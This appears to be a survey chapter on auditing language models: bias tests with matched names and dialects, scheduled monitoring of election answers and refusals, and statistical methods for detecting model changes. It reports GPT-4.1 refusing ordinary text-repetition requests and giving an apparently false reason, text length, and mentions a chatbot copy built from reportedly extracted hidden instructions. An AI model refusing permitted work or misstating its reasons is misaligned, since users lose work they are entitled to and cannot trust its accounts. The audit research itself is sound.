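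Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the form of the question could explain such conflicts. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating applicants one at a time but penalised some when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, covering hiring, lending and medical triage, and asked for a rating, a decision or a ranking. They did not find the reversal, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction. In the rankings, the estimated benefit of being listed first was about twice the largest demographic effect, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that it was larger.

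Their null result does not rule out small differences in treatment. When they planted a gap of half a rank in the triage data, their analysis recovered almost all of it, but it could not reliably detect planted gaps of a tenth of a rank or less. In another check, rewording the instructions seemed to turn the result against black applicants, but the researchers then noticed that the black and white names had appeared on different applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the difference shrank from 0.32 to 0.01.

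This evidence doesn't establish which groups language models in general favor in hiring, because each result is specific to a model, task and form of question. All of these audits also used the researchers' own instructions, not those of a screening product that an employer had bought.

### Auditing a chatbot across dialects

Customers may never tell a chatbot their names, but they always write in some dialect. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, set out an audit in five steps that needs only black-box access:

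1. Choose a chatbot and decide how to query it.
2. Collect realistic questions, from users if possible, or from the company's own suggestions.
3. Rewrite each question in several dialects.
4. Send every version, repeating it if the answers vary, and define a good answer. Withholding the solution is a fault in a shopping assistant but may be right for a tutor.
5. Compare the quality of the answers across dialects.

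Harvey and colleagues recommend writing new questions because existing pairs of texts can differ in more than dialect. Earlier researchers paired tweets in African American English with crowdworkers' "translations" into standard English. In over 10% of the pairs, the original tweet contained more swear words, so differences in a model's outputs might have been due to the swearing.

The researchers tested the framework on Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, with questions that Amazon had published. They used a rule-based program to convert the questions into Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English, and also made versions without capitals or punctuation and versions with typos. They entered all 720 prompts by hand in Amazon's mobile app. Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to questions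 in standard English.

African American and Singaporean English often leave out the verb "to be", and Rufus often failed to answer questions phrased that way. When a question included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus answered wrongly 6 times out of 108. When the question was "This jacket machine washable?", it went wrong 25 times out of 36, searching for other products instead of answering. This shows a bias against that grammar. It doesn't establish a bias against people who speak the dialect, because a program wrote the prompts and speakers may write to a chatbot differently. The program also left many of the Chicano English prompts identical to the standard ones, so the test of that dialect was weak.

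Entering hundreds of prompts into a chatbot by hand is slow, so an auditor can instead build a copy by giving the chatbot's hidden instructions to a model available through an API, and then query the copy with a script. Harvey and colleagues advise testing the real chatbot if the auditor has the resources. A copy is unlikely to be faithful unless the auditor knows the hidden instructions and can query the same underlying model. If the auditor can't reproduce the real product's safeguards, the copy may still be useful for judging things those safeguards don't affect. Khan Academy's tutor, for example, used a calculator, so a copy without one would make arithmetic mistakes that pupils never see. The auditor should also give a small set of prompts to both the copy and the real chatbot and compare the answers.

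The researchers acknowledge that their own copy of Rufus was a poor candidate by these standards. Amazon's model is proprietary, and the instructions came from a web page that claimed to have extracted them, but nobody had verified this. Like Rufus, the copy still responded with less certainty to minority dialects, and the two systems' responses matched more than 90% of the time in whether they expressed uncertainty or asked for clarification. That match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two systems that each responded this way to their own random 5% of prompts would match about 90% of the time by chance. The copy also had no access to Amazon's products, so the researchers could not check whether it made the errors they had found in Rufus.

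### What else does a name suggest?

A name can suggest age and class as well as race. "Gary", for example, suggests an older man than "Jayden". If a model marks down "Jamal", a single matched pair can't show whether it is reacting to race or to presumed class. Auditors can reduce this problem by keeping other details the same, as Gao's team did with the candidates' age, schools and past employers. Using many names for each group also helps, because the result should not depend on one or two of them. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by leaving out each name in turn, but conceded that they still could not separate race from class. This uncertainty affects the explanation more than the finding, because the model marks down "Jamal" in either case.

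Auditors can also check a result by signalling the same trait in different ways. For *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice. They signalled race with a name, African American English, an earlier conversation or a plain statement. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two signals produced racial gaps in clearly opposite directions. An auditor who relied on one signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender. The majority isn't necessarily right, but a finding that depends on the signal is a poor basis for a general claim about race.

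Names may also be too weak a signal of race. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the race of users with black-associated names, it answered "black" only 9% to 36% of the time, depending on the list of names, compared with 99% when the prompt stated the user's race. A name test may therefore find no unequal treatment only because the model didn't infer the trait. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic signals and reporting the results for each separately. Every added signal multiplies the number of queries, so the auditor's budget limits how many signals an audit can include.

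Balakrishnan (2022), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, a summary of a paper by Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, points out that in real life nobody's race changes while everything else about them stays the same. Choosing better names would not solve this problem, because a screener that ignored names but marked down graduates of historically black colleges would still pass a name test. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, looked for this kind of effect by adding an affiliation with either a historically black college or a mainly white one to anonymous résumés, and found that this alone biased models' decisions.

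### Prompts and final decisions

Karvonen and Marks also give the strongest evidence that the prompt can change an audit's result. Models that looked fair with a simple prompt showed gaps of up to 12 points in interview rates, favouring black and female candidates, once the prompt included details such as the company's name and culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%. Vohra and Ravikiran found no effect when they reworded their instructions in two ways, but they added no such details. An auditor testing a model through an API should try several realistic prompts and report the range of results. An auditor who tests a deployed product directly, as Harvey's team did with Rufus, doesn't have to guess the instructions because the company has already written them.

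How much a gap in scores affects decisions also depends on the employer's cut-off. In the experiment that VoxDev describes, score differences of a fraction of a point out of 100 would produce differences of 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points in the chance of advancing if the employer accepted scores of 80 or more. The same score differences would hardly matter if nearly everyone cleared the cut-off.

People may also overrule the system. Balakrishnan points out that an unfair manager can ignore a fair recommendation, and presumably a fair manager could ignore a biased one. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 528 people, who chose three of five job candidates with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, they chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. For high-status jobs, they favoured white candidates about 75% of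 the time when about three-quarters of the recommendations did, and 90% of the time when all of them did. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor sometimes followed them.

The participants were online volunteers paid for about 25 minutes, not recruiters, and the simulated bias was far larger than the gaps of up to 3 points that Gao measured. The experiment doesn't show how much of a small bias would remain after human review, but it gives reason not to assume that a reviewer will remove it.

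### Repeating the pairs in waves

Gao's audit compared older and newer models in a single study, and it shows how quickly a result can go out of date. Across three OpenAI models released between 2023 and 2026, the gap went from 2.1 points in favour of white names to 0.6 in favour of black names, and then to no clear gap. Geiger and colleagues asked each of four versions of ChatGPT for salary advice 98,800 times, varying the new employee's pronouns, university and degree. All four gave significantly different figures by gender, but the differences between versions were larger, and many of the biases about universities and degrees did not carry over from one version to another. ChatGPT also moved users to a different version when they used up their quota, so the advice could change within a session.

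Submitting the same pairs in every wave lets an auditor separate a change in how strict the system is from a change in how unequally it treats people. If an update makes a screener reject more people, both versions of the résumé will do worse, but the gap between them may not change. The method also works with stated identities, which researchers attached to questions they repeated throughout the 2024 US election.

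Suppose the auditor with 60 and 30 split pairs repeats her audit after an update and gets 45 and 45. The gap fell from 3 points to zero, but both measurements are noisy. If she treats the two audits as independent, the z-score for the change is 30/√(90 + 90), or about 2.2, compared with 3.2 for the original gap. She would need about twice as many pairs in each audit to be as sure of the change as she was of the original gap.

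## What does asking the same questions on a schedule reveal?

Matched inputs can miss a change that affects every user alike. If a chatbot stops answering a question about abortion, it stops for both members of a matched pair, and the gap between them stays at zero. An auditor can catch such a change by running the same set of prompts on a schedule. Showing that the answers changed is usually easier than working out why.

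### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was an early comparison of this kind. It tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all available through OpenAI's API, on the same eight tasks. When the models were told to think step by step and decide whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4 also became less likely to answer sensitive questions and opinion surveys, but it improved on questions that require combining several facts. Both models made more formatting mistakes when writing code.

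Critics objected that some of the apparent losses of ability were changes in format or habit. The paper's figures on prime numbers largely support them. GPT-4's answers averaged 638 characters in March, because they included its working, and about four in June, the length of "[No]". The June version called nearly every number composite. The two shares given in the paper add up to 98.7%, though it prints the sum as 99.7%. Half of the 1,000 test numbers were composite, so a model that always answered "composite" would score 50%.

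The researchers also asked the questions without the request to think step by step. The March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, which narrowed the gap from about 33 points to under 9. The March version was therefore also weak at the task when it didn't write out its working. Most of the original drop apparently occurred because the June version had stopped writing out its working when asked to.

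Part of GPT-3.5's gain has a similar explanation. The March version tended to write "No" first and then reason to the correct conclusion, but its opening answer still counted as wrong. The June version reasoned before answering. The coding test was also sensitive to format. An output succeeded only if it ran exactly as written and passed the tests, so a correct program would fail if the model put anything around it that wasn't code.

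For a business that feeds a model's replies straight into other software, it hardly matters whether the model has lost an ability or only responds differently to the same prompt, since the software breaks either way. The difference matters a good deal for a claim that GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics, because a differently worded prompt might have led the model to show its working again. An auditor can guard against confusing the two by asking each question in more than one form and saving the whole reply, not just the score.

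Chen and colleagues compared two versions whose dates they knew. Their results can't show what OpenAI changed between those dates, or what users of the ChatGPT app saw. An auditor who wants to find unannounced changes has to keep asking the same questions on a schedule.

### A panel for an election

For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) asked language models the same questions almost every day from July to November 2024. They wrote 573 questions about the election and asked each in 22 forms, once plainly and 21 times with an addition such as "I am a Democrat" or "Explain your reasoning". Another 32 questions from standard tests of mathematics, medicine and general knowledge brought the total to 12,638 queries per model.

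The panel went to 12 models. Eight had no internet access, and a ninth, from Perplexity, had built-in web search. The researchers made the other three by connecting models to Google Search. They left out consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT, although they acknowledged that most people use them. The apps limited how many questions a user could send and adapted to earlier chats, so a clean test would have needed new accounts every day.

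An answer can change because the system has changed or because the world has. To separate the two, Cen and colleagues divided their questions by whether the right answer should depend on the news. The 158 fixed-answer questions, which they call endogenous, included "When is the 2024 US presidential election?" and questions about candidates' records before 2024. The 415 event-dependent questions, which they call exogenous, included how a particular state would vote. If a chatbot with web search changes its forecast for Pennsylvania in October, it may have found a new poll. If it also starts describing the pre-2024 debate about healthcare differently, a new poll is unlikely to explain that change.

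Models without internet access provide another check. They can't retrieve news, so any change in their answers, even to questions about current events, must come from the system or from how the auditor queries it.

To compare thousands of free-text answers, the researchers used a small language model to turn each answer into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding. Answers with similar meanings get similar lists. For each question they averaged the lists over all the days, then measured how far each day's answer lay from that average:

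distance = 1 − (u · v)/(|u| |v|),

where u is the list for one day's answer and v is the average. The distance is 0 if the two point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Measuring from the average has a weakness. If a system changes exactly halfway through the study, the average lies midway between the old answers and the new ones, both are equally far from it, and the graph stays flat. Measuring from the first week's answers would avoid this.

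### Steps, drifts and noise

Cen's team found both gradual drifts and sudden steps, in which the answers moved to a new level and stayed there. The steps came on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October 2024, and only the last has a known cause. The researchers had been querying GPT-4o by its general name, and OpenAI switched that name from a May version of the model to an August one. As expected, this step appeared only in GPT-4o's answers.

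The step on 3 September is harder to explain. It affected several models from both OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, and the researchers could not match it to any known update. They had requested Claude 3.5 Sonnet by a dated version, which should not have changed. Rival companies seldom change their models on the same day, so the cause may be a change in the auditors' own set-up. The researchers switched to a different Perplexity model on that date, so they may have edited something else in the query script too. Gemini's steady answers make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out.

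A step change also may not matter much to users. Before 3 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically declined to forecast the vote by explaining that an accurate prediction was impossible, and afterwards it declined with an apology. The researchers could detect such a small change because it recurred across many questions.

Stable answers to fixed-answer questions don't show that a system is unchanged, though a change in them is good evidence that it has changed. Around 24 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without internet access, changed its answers to event-dependent questions but not to fixed-answer ones. Tighter company rules on election forecasts could produce this pattern, because they wouldn't affect questions about the date of the election. An auditor who had only a version with web search would probably have attributed the change to the news.

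Besides steps and drifts, the researchers saw day-to-day fluctuations in the answers of models without internet access, even though they had set these models to temperature zero, which should remove chance from the choice of words. Gemini's answers fluctuated more than most. The cause is unknown. Auditors need formal tests to tell such fluctuations from real changes.

To save money, the researchers cut off each answer after 128 tokens (words or parts of words). Models with web search often used up this allowance summarising the question, which made their answers look more alike than they were. This is probably why Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search seemed unaffected by the steps. Even with the cut-off, the study cost $33,482, on top of $11,300 in free credits from OpenAI and Google.

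### Refusals on Israel and abortion

A narrower panel can use a much simpler measure than embeddings. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) introduced AI Watchman, a system that tracks what models refuse to write. It covers 421 social issues, most of them from the Pew Research Center's research topics, plus 20 that Chinese websites censor heavily. The researchers collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on these issues, saving one version of each so that later edits could not affect the results, and asked each model to repeat the text. Each request has only one right answer, which makes it an extreme case of a fixed-answer question.

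Every two weeks, AI Watchman queried OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and, in both English and Chinese, the Chinese company DeepSeek's model. Once a week, it ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate filter for harmful content. Average refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. On topics that are sensitive in China, DeepSeek's model refused about 31% of requests and GPT-5 refused 0.4%.

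The lower rate for GPT-5 fits OpenAI's announcement that the model would refuse less often, but nearly all of the difference comes from refusals that gave the length of the text as a reason. According to Dai and colleagues, these made up 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without them, the rates are roughly 1.2% for GPT-4.1 and 1.1% for GPT-5. Length was probably not the real reason, since the data contain more than 380 instances in which GPT-4.1 repeated an article longer than one it had called too long.

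The software also identifies refusals by stock phrases, and the researchers had to write an almost entirely new list for GPT-5. They left out cases where a model didn't openly refuse but gave a summary instead, or stopped partway. DeepSeek once responded to a text about Taiwan by writing that the island was an "inalienable part of China". A model that switches from refusing to substituting other text would appear to have become more open.

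The researchers noticed two sudden rises in refusals. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's rate on abortion rose from zero to 20%, and about a week later GPT-4.1's reached 30%. These percentages represent only a few pages. GPT-5's 20% consisted of two, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". The rise on Israel probably came from about four, since the researchers had collected about ten pages per topic.

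AI Watchman sends each page once per wave, so a rise this small could be chance. To check the rise on abortion, the researchers sent four pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each:

| Page | Result in the regular wave | Open refusals in 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| "History of abortion" | refused | 100 |
| "Abortion" | newly refused | 88 |
| "Anti-abortion movements" | not refused | 75 |
| "Skilled worker" (for comparison) | not refused | 0 |

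In the other 12 reruns of "Abortion", the model avoided the task without openly refusing. If GPT-4.1 had always refused this page 88% of the time, the page would have passed in two earlier waves in a row only about once in 70 tries. The reruns therefore support the researchers' conclusion that refusals probably increased. But "Anti-abortion movements" had passed in the regular wave, although the model refused it three times out of four in the reruns. With a single query per wave, such a page can seem to change status even when the system has not changed.

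These reruns tested only GPT-4.1. The evidence for the earlier rise in GPT-5 comes from two pages in a single wave, and one of the researchers later reported that the rate was back to normal a week after that. The rise could have been a brief change in the system or just noise.

### Why timing does not show a policy decision

In the first days of September 2025, Texas legislators debated and passed a bill that let private citizens sue distributors of abortion pills. In August, the war in Gaza and negotiations for a ceasefire were in the news. Dai's team raised the possibility that OpenAI was responding to political pressure, but said that the patterns could also come from randomness or unrelated updates.

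A jump in refusals close to a news event may be a coincidence. AI Watchman follows 52 categories of issues across several systems, and subjects like Israel and abortion are in the news most of the time, so some jumps will fall close to an event even if no company is paying attention to the news. The dates are also approximate, because a wave took about ten days to run and the researchers dated all of its answers by the day it finished. Some of GPT-5's answers in the wave of 2 September may therefore come from late August.

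A policy decision would probably also affect more than one system. GPT-4.1 refused more pages about Israel, but GPT-5 and the moderation filter did not. OpenAI may have been testing a rule on one model, as the researchers suggest, or an update made for another reason may have had a side effect. GPT-5's explanations for its refusals on abortion cited medical instructions and dosages, which would fit a general tightening of medical safety rules. A model's stated reasons are weak evidence, though, as its predecessor's explanations about length show. To establish that OpenAI made a policy decision, an auditor would need evidence from inside the company, such as an announcement, a document or a witness.

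More frequent waves and routine reruns would narrow down the explanations, but they cost money. One wave cost about $10 for DeepSeek in both languages, $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5. Weekly waves for all three models would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 a year in API fees, and the researchers estimate that repeating every query enough times to calculate margins of error could multiply this by a hundred. These fees don't include the hours people spent reading replies to find new kinds of refusal.

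### Thirty days in the consumer apps

Both of these projects queried models through APIs. Vasilyev (2026) instead used the ordinary chat interfaces for *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*. From 13 September to 12 October 2026, he asked five chatbot configurations to judge 40 actions by recent American presidents on a scale from −5 to +5, and 15 hypothetical reforms on a scale from 1 to 5. The configurations were Mistral's chatbot, Google's Gemini Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings.

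Vasilyev got around the limits that had kept Cen's team out of the apps by putting all the items of one kind into a single prompt. He sent 600 prompts, each in a fresh temporary chat, and got 16,500 judgments. But the chatbot judges the items together, so their order can affect the scores. He shuffled the items every day and used the same order for both of that day's runs. Answers from consecutive days differed more than answers from the same day, by 0.08 to 0.20 points on the scale for presidential actions, and he thinks the shuffling was the most likely cause. Because the date and the order changed together, he could not fully separate their effects. Using several orders each day would have let him do so.

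The judgments were otherwise fairly stable. When two configurations were asked on the same day, one scored an action positive and the other scored it negative only about 4% of the time. For most configurations, waiting 25 days changed the scores less than switching to another company's chatbot. But three services changed during the month, and a user would have had trouble noticing.

Mistral's change was the most visible. On 27 September its incognito mode became "Temporary chat", and a day later a separate option called Think disappeared. The chatbot's comments on presidential actions grew from 31 characters to 90, its scores became milder, and its stated confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5. Mistral was moving accounts to a new version of the product and did not say which model it used.

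A change in Claude Sonnet 5 became apparent only through a question about the model itself. Vasilyev asked it every day when its training data ended, and its usual answer was January 2026. On six days between 18 and 24 September, its answer was August 2026. On those days it also wrote longer comments and rated the reforms as less important and less contested. On 22 September its answer was January again, and the length of its comments and its ratings of how contested the reforms were returned to their usual levels. A model's statements about itself are unreliable, but here they changed together with its other behaviour, which suggests that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name.

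Claude Opus 5's judgments became markedly more neutral at both effort settings on five of the seven days from 15 to 21 September, but nothing outside its judgments showed a change. On those five days, it scored 8% of actions as zero at the lower setting and 14% at the higher one, compared with at most 2.5% on other days. This ended on 22 September, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and the cause is unknown. Vasilyev had picked out the five days by looking at the data, which makes it easy to mistake noise for a pattern. So he also compared all the days before the release with all the days after it, a split he had not chosen from the scores, and 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly.

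The episodes at Anthropic would have been easy to miss without daily questions. Weekly questions would have coincided with at most one of Opus 5's unusual days, which matters for deciding how often an auditor should sample.

### Slow political drift

Other changes take months to appear. For *Changing Tunes* (2026), Nogueira and colleagues asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 200 questions on 12 political topics every week for 36 weeks. The answers stayed generally neutral but shifted slightly to the right, more on some topics than others. The models also hedged more over time.

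This drift may consist partly of sudden changes. The shifts often coincided with the release of new versions, and several small jumps at different times look like gradual change when averaged together. The same thing happened in Vasilyev's data, where Mistral's answers seemed to differ steadily more as the number of days between them grew, mostly because of a single change on 27 September. Plotting each model separately, with release dates marked, would show whether the change was sudden or gradual.

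It is also hard to tell how much of the shift came from the models. Nogueira's team based its questions on real changes in regulation, so many of the answers may depend on events. If a government repeals an environmental rule, an accurate description of current policy may move to the right even though the model has not changed. Questions with fixed answers on the same topics would help separate changes in the models from changes in policy.

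### When the right answer changes

An answer that never changes can be a problem for a fact-checker. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asks leading chatbots the same questions every day. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) covers the first ten weeks, for which the charity's staff assessed the replies to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact judges replies on accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on questions that matter to democracy.

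Two of these criteria, consistency and accuracy, can conflict. A chatbot that gives the same figure for asylum support every day is consistent, but its answer becomes wrong once the government changes the figure. The auditor therefore has to record the correct answer for each date as well as the chatbot's answer. Many replies were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented old information as current, and several gave a single rule for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. One careful round of questions would have revealed the second error, but daily questioning is needed to catch the first when it starts.

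An auditor can also schedule the same questions before and after a known event. In a trial in August, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about false claims circulating online, both before and after it published articles correcting them. Several chatbots repeated misinformation both times. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* reports dozens of major errors in that trial. Because the charity knew when each correction had appeared, it could tell which errors chatbots made after the correction was online.

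### The case for permanent monitoring

Most of these studies ended after a few months. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue that this kind of monitoring should be permanent, and compare it to the long-running surveys that economists use to follow families and the labour market. Their main argument is that the answers change often and are lost unless somebody saves them. Metaxa, who also worked on AI Watchman, had already made this argument about search engines. Cen's team and Vasilyev have released the answers they collected so that others can study them.

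They give two further reasons why language models are hard to study, which are that companies build them into larger products and that those products increasingly adapt to each user. Asking questions through an API on a schedule does little to address either problem. Even Vasilyev, who used the real apps, chose temporary chats so that earlier conversations would not affect the answers. A permanent monitor built this way would record what the system tells a user with no history. Studying personalisation would require many accounts with different histories and would cost many times more.

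Metaxa and Engler recommend sending each prompt 15 to 25 times to get a reliable result. At AI Watchman's prices, a year of weekly waves would then cost between $170,000 and $360,000 for one panel and three models. Metaxa and Engler want AI companies to offer researchers cheaper access, foundations and universities to share the infrastructure, the US National Science Foundation to fund such work, and legislators to protect auditors from lawsuits.

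A cheaper option is to send each prompt once and repeat only those whose answers seem to have changed, as Dai's team did on the topic of abortion. This would save most of the money but miss some changes, because a page that the model now refuses three times in four can still be accepted the one time it is sent.

Money also can't recover past answers to a question that nobody thought to ask. Cen's team designed its panel around Joe Biden and Donald Trump, and added Kamala Harris on 23 July 2024, two days after Biden withdrew from the race. The study therefore has no earlier answers about her to compare with the later ones.

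## How can an auditor tell a real change from noise?

If a chatbot refuses 4 of an auditor's 200 questions in March and 8 in June, its refusal rate has doubled, but an unchanged chatbot with a 3% refusal rate would produce a gap at least this large about three times in ten. AI Watchman ran into this problem with its handful of pages about abortion and had to rerun them. An auditor can prepare by measuring how much an unchanged system's answers vary, then asking enough questions to distinguish a real change from that variation.

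### Sources of noise

Much of the variation comes from the model's random choice of words, but servers add some too, even at temperature zero. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and both the other requests in the batch and the chip used can slightly alter the result. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" for two weeks and recorded the probabilities it gave to the possible first words of its reply, which kept changing throughout. Such server noise may explain the daily fluctuations that Cen's team saw.

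Shuffling the items within a prompt, as Vasilyev did, adds noise too. Keeping one order throughout removes that noise but makes the result specific to that order.

The scorer, whether a person or another AI model, also makes mistakes. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, had an AI scorer label the same 600 replies twice, and the labels matched 98.5% of the time. In Kaplan's comparisons between models, the scorer accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability, and the models' own randomness accounted for most of the rest. When the scorer contributes so little of the variability, an auditor gains more from adding questions than from improving the scorer.

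A scorer can also be consistently wrong. Another of Kaplan's tests used a scorer that recognised only 77% of medical answers known to be harmful. If the same scorer marks every wave, this kind of error can't create a change where there is none, but it makes a real change look smaller. A rise in harmful answers from 10% to 20% would appear as a rise from 7.7% to 15.4%. If the auditor switches to a newer scorer between waves, the switch can look like a change in the system, so she should keep the old replies and have the new scorer mark them too.

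### The null test

A null test compares two samples from an unchanged system, so any difference between them is noise. Twin accounts serve the same purpose in sock-puppet audits. Kaplan tested two small open models in 40 configurations, asking each configuration every question twice. On questions about self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. Ten significant differences would have meant that the margins of error were too narrow.

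Kaplan ran his own copies of the models, so he knew they hadn't changed. Someone testing a commercial chatbot doesn't know whether it has changed. If she takes her two samples within the same hour, the system has probably stayed the same, but she misses any noise that varies from day to day or from server to server. Kaplan's readings of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers. If she takes the samples a week apart, she captures this noise but may also capture a real update. She can run null tests at several intervals, and put the same questions on the same days to an open model on a machine she controls. If the results for both systems jump, the cause is probably her own script or scorer.

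### How many questions are enough?

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real change of a given size. For a change in a refusal rate from p₁ to p₂, the number of independent queries needed in each wave is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. For a rise from 2% to 4%, this is

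n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,140.

The auditor with 200 questions therefore had far too few. Smaller changes take many more queries to detect, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800 queries per wave. Kaplan applies the same arithmetic to studies of misaligned behaviour, which often report rates below 1%. Telling 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

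An auditor needs more queries when some of them are paraphrases of the same question. Kaplan wrote 30 questions on self-interest and had a model paraphrase each in six ways, making 180 prompts. But a tested model that answers one wording badly will often answer the other five badly too, so the 180 replies contain less information than replies to 180 different questions. In his data, this multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. If the variance tripled, the auditor who needed 1,140 independent queries would need about 3,400.

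To calculate the margin of error, Kaplan resampled whole questions rather than single paraphrases. He drew 30 questions at random from his 30, allowing repeats, included all the paraphrases of each one drawn, and recalculated the result. He did this 10,000 times and used the middle 95% of the results as the margin of error. Resampling single paraphrases would usually have made the margin too narrow. The same problem arises when an auditor repeats a prompt, as in *Fake Friend*, which collected 20 responses to each one, and resamples single responses rather than whole prompts.

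Asking the same questions in both waves reduces the noise, for the same reason that pairing résumés does. With this design and 30 questions, Kaplan could detect a change of about 3 points in a model that gave the desired answer about 95% of the time. For models whose answers varied more, the smallest detectable change was between 6.5 and 11 points. Halving the smallest detectable change would take four times as many questions.

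These limits also affect what an auditor can conclude when she finds no significant change. If her test can detect only changes of 10 points or more, the system could still have become 5 points worse. Kaplan therefore reports the range of changes that the results don't rule out, for example "within 3 points either way".

### One distribution or two?

A refusal rate measures only one feature of the answers. An auditor can also test whether two sets of outputs come from the same distribution, meaning that the system gives each possible answer with the same probability as before. Statisticians call this the two-sample problem, and a permutation test is a simple way to approach it.

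Suppose 1 of 10 replies was a refusal in March and 6 of 10 were in June. If nothing has changed, every way of dividing the 20 replies into two groups of ten was equally likely. So the auditor shuffles all 20 replies, deals them into two groups of ten and records the difference in refusals, repeating this a few thousand times. About 5.7% of the deals produce a difference of five or more in either direction. This share is the p-value, and it is just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, even though 1 against 6 looks like a large difference.

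A permutation test, which shuffles the dates of the replies, works for any measure of difference, including ones with no textbook formula. It assumes that the replies are interchangeable if the system has not changed. If the auditor asks several questions, she must shuffle the dates within each question. If replies from the same hour resemble each other because of the server, she must keep them together when she shuffles, or she will mistake server noise for a change.

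### Comparing whole replies

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses the two-sample question to check companies that rent out other developers' models. Such a company can save money by quantizing the model (storing its internal numbers less precisely) without telling customers.

Their test measures the similarity of two replies by lining them up and counting the positions where they match. It then calculates

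distance = average similarity within sample A + average similarity within sample B − 2 × average similarity between A and B.

If replies match at 30 positions on average within each sample but at only 22 between samples, the distance is 30 + 30 − (2 × 22) = 16. If the model has not changed, the distance should be close to zero. To set the threshold for a real change, the auditor can use a permutation test or draw repeated samples from the original model. In simulations with 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models with a hidden statistical watermark.

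In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that offered versions of Meta's Llama models. They compared each endpoint's outputs with those from Meta's published weights (the model's learned numbers) and flagged 11 endpoints. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) later applied the test to unofficial resellers and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers distinguishable from the official model's. The paper cautions that passing the test does not prove a model is genuine, since the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

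A single audit cost under a dollar, but Chauvin's team estimated that monitoring one endpoint hourly would cost $146 a year, so they looked for a cheaper method.

### Tracking probabilities

Before a model writes a token, it gives every possible token a probability. Some APIs report the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called log probabilities, along with the reply. These log probabilities contain far more information than the chosen token alone, because a small change to the model will shift many probabilities slightly even when the chosen token stays the same.

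Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x", request a single token in reply and record the log probabilities. For each token i they average the values over the first sample (aᵢ) and the second (bᵢ), and then calculate

S = average over all tokens of |aᵢ − bᵢ|.

If three tokens averaged −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 in the first sample and −0.7, −1.1 and −3.3 in the second, S would be (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3)/3 = 0.2. A permutation test then shows whether server noise could explain a value that large.

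The researchers tested this method on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models. Given an altered model and an unaltered one, it scored the altered one higher 91.5% of the time. Model Equality Testing did so 67% of the time, and guessing would do so 50% of the time. The first method could often detect a single step of fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. Querying an endpoint once an hour costs $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

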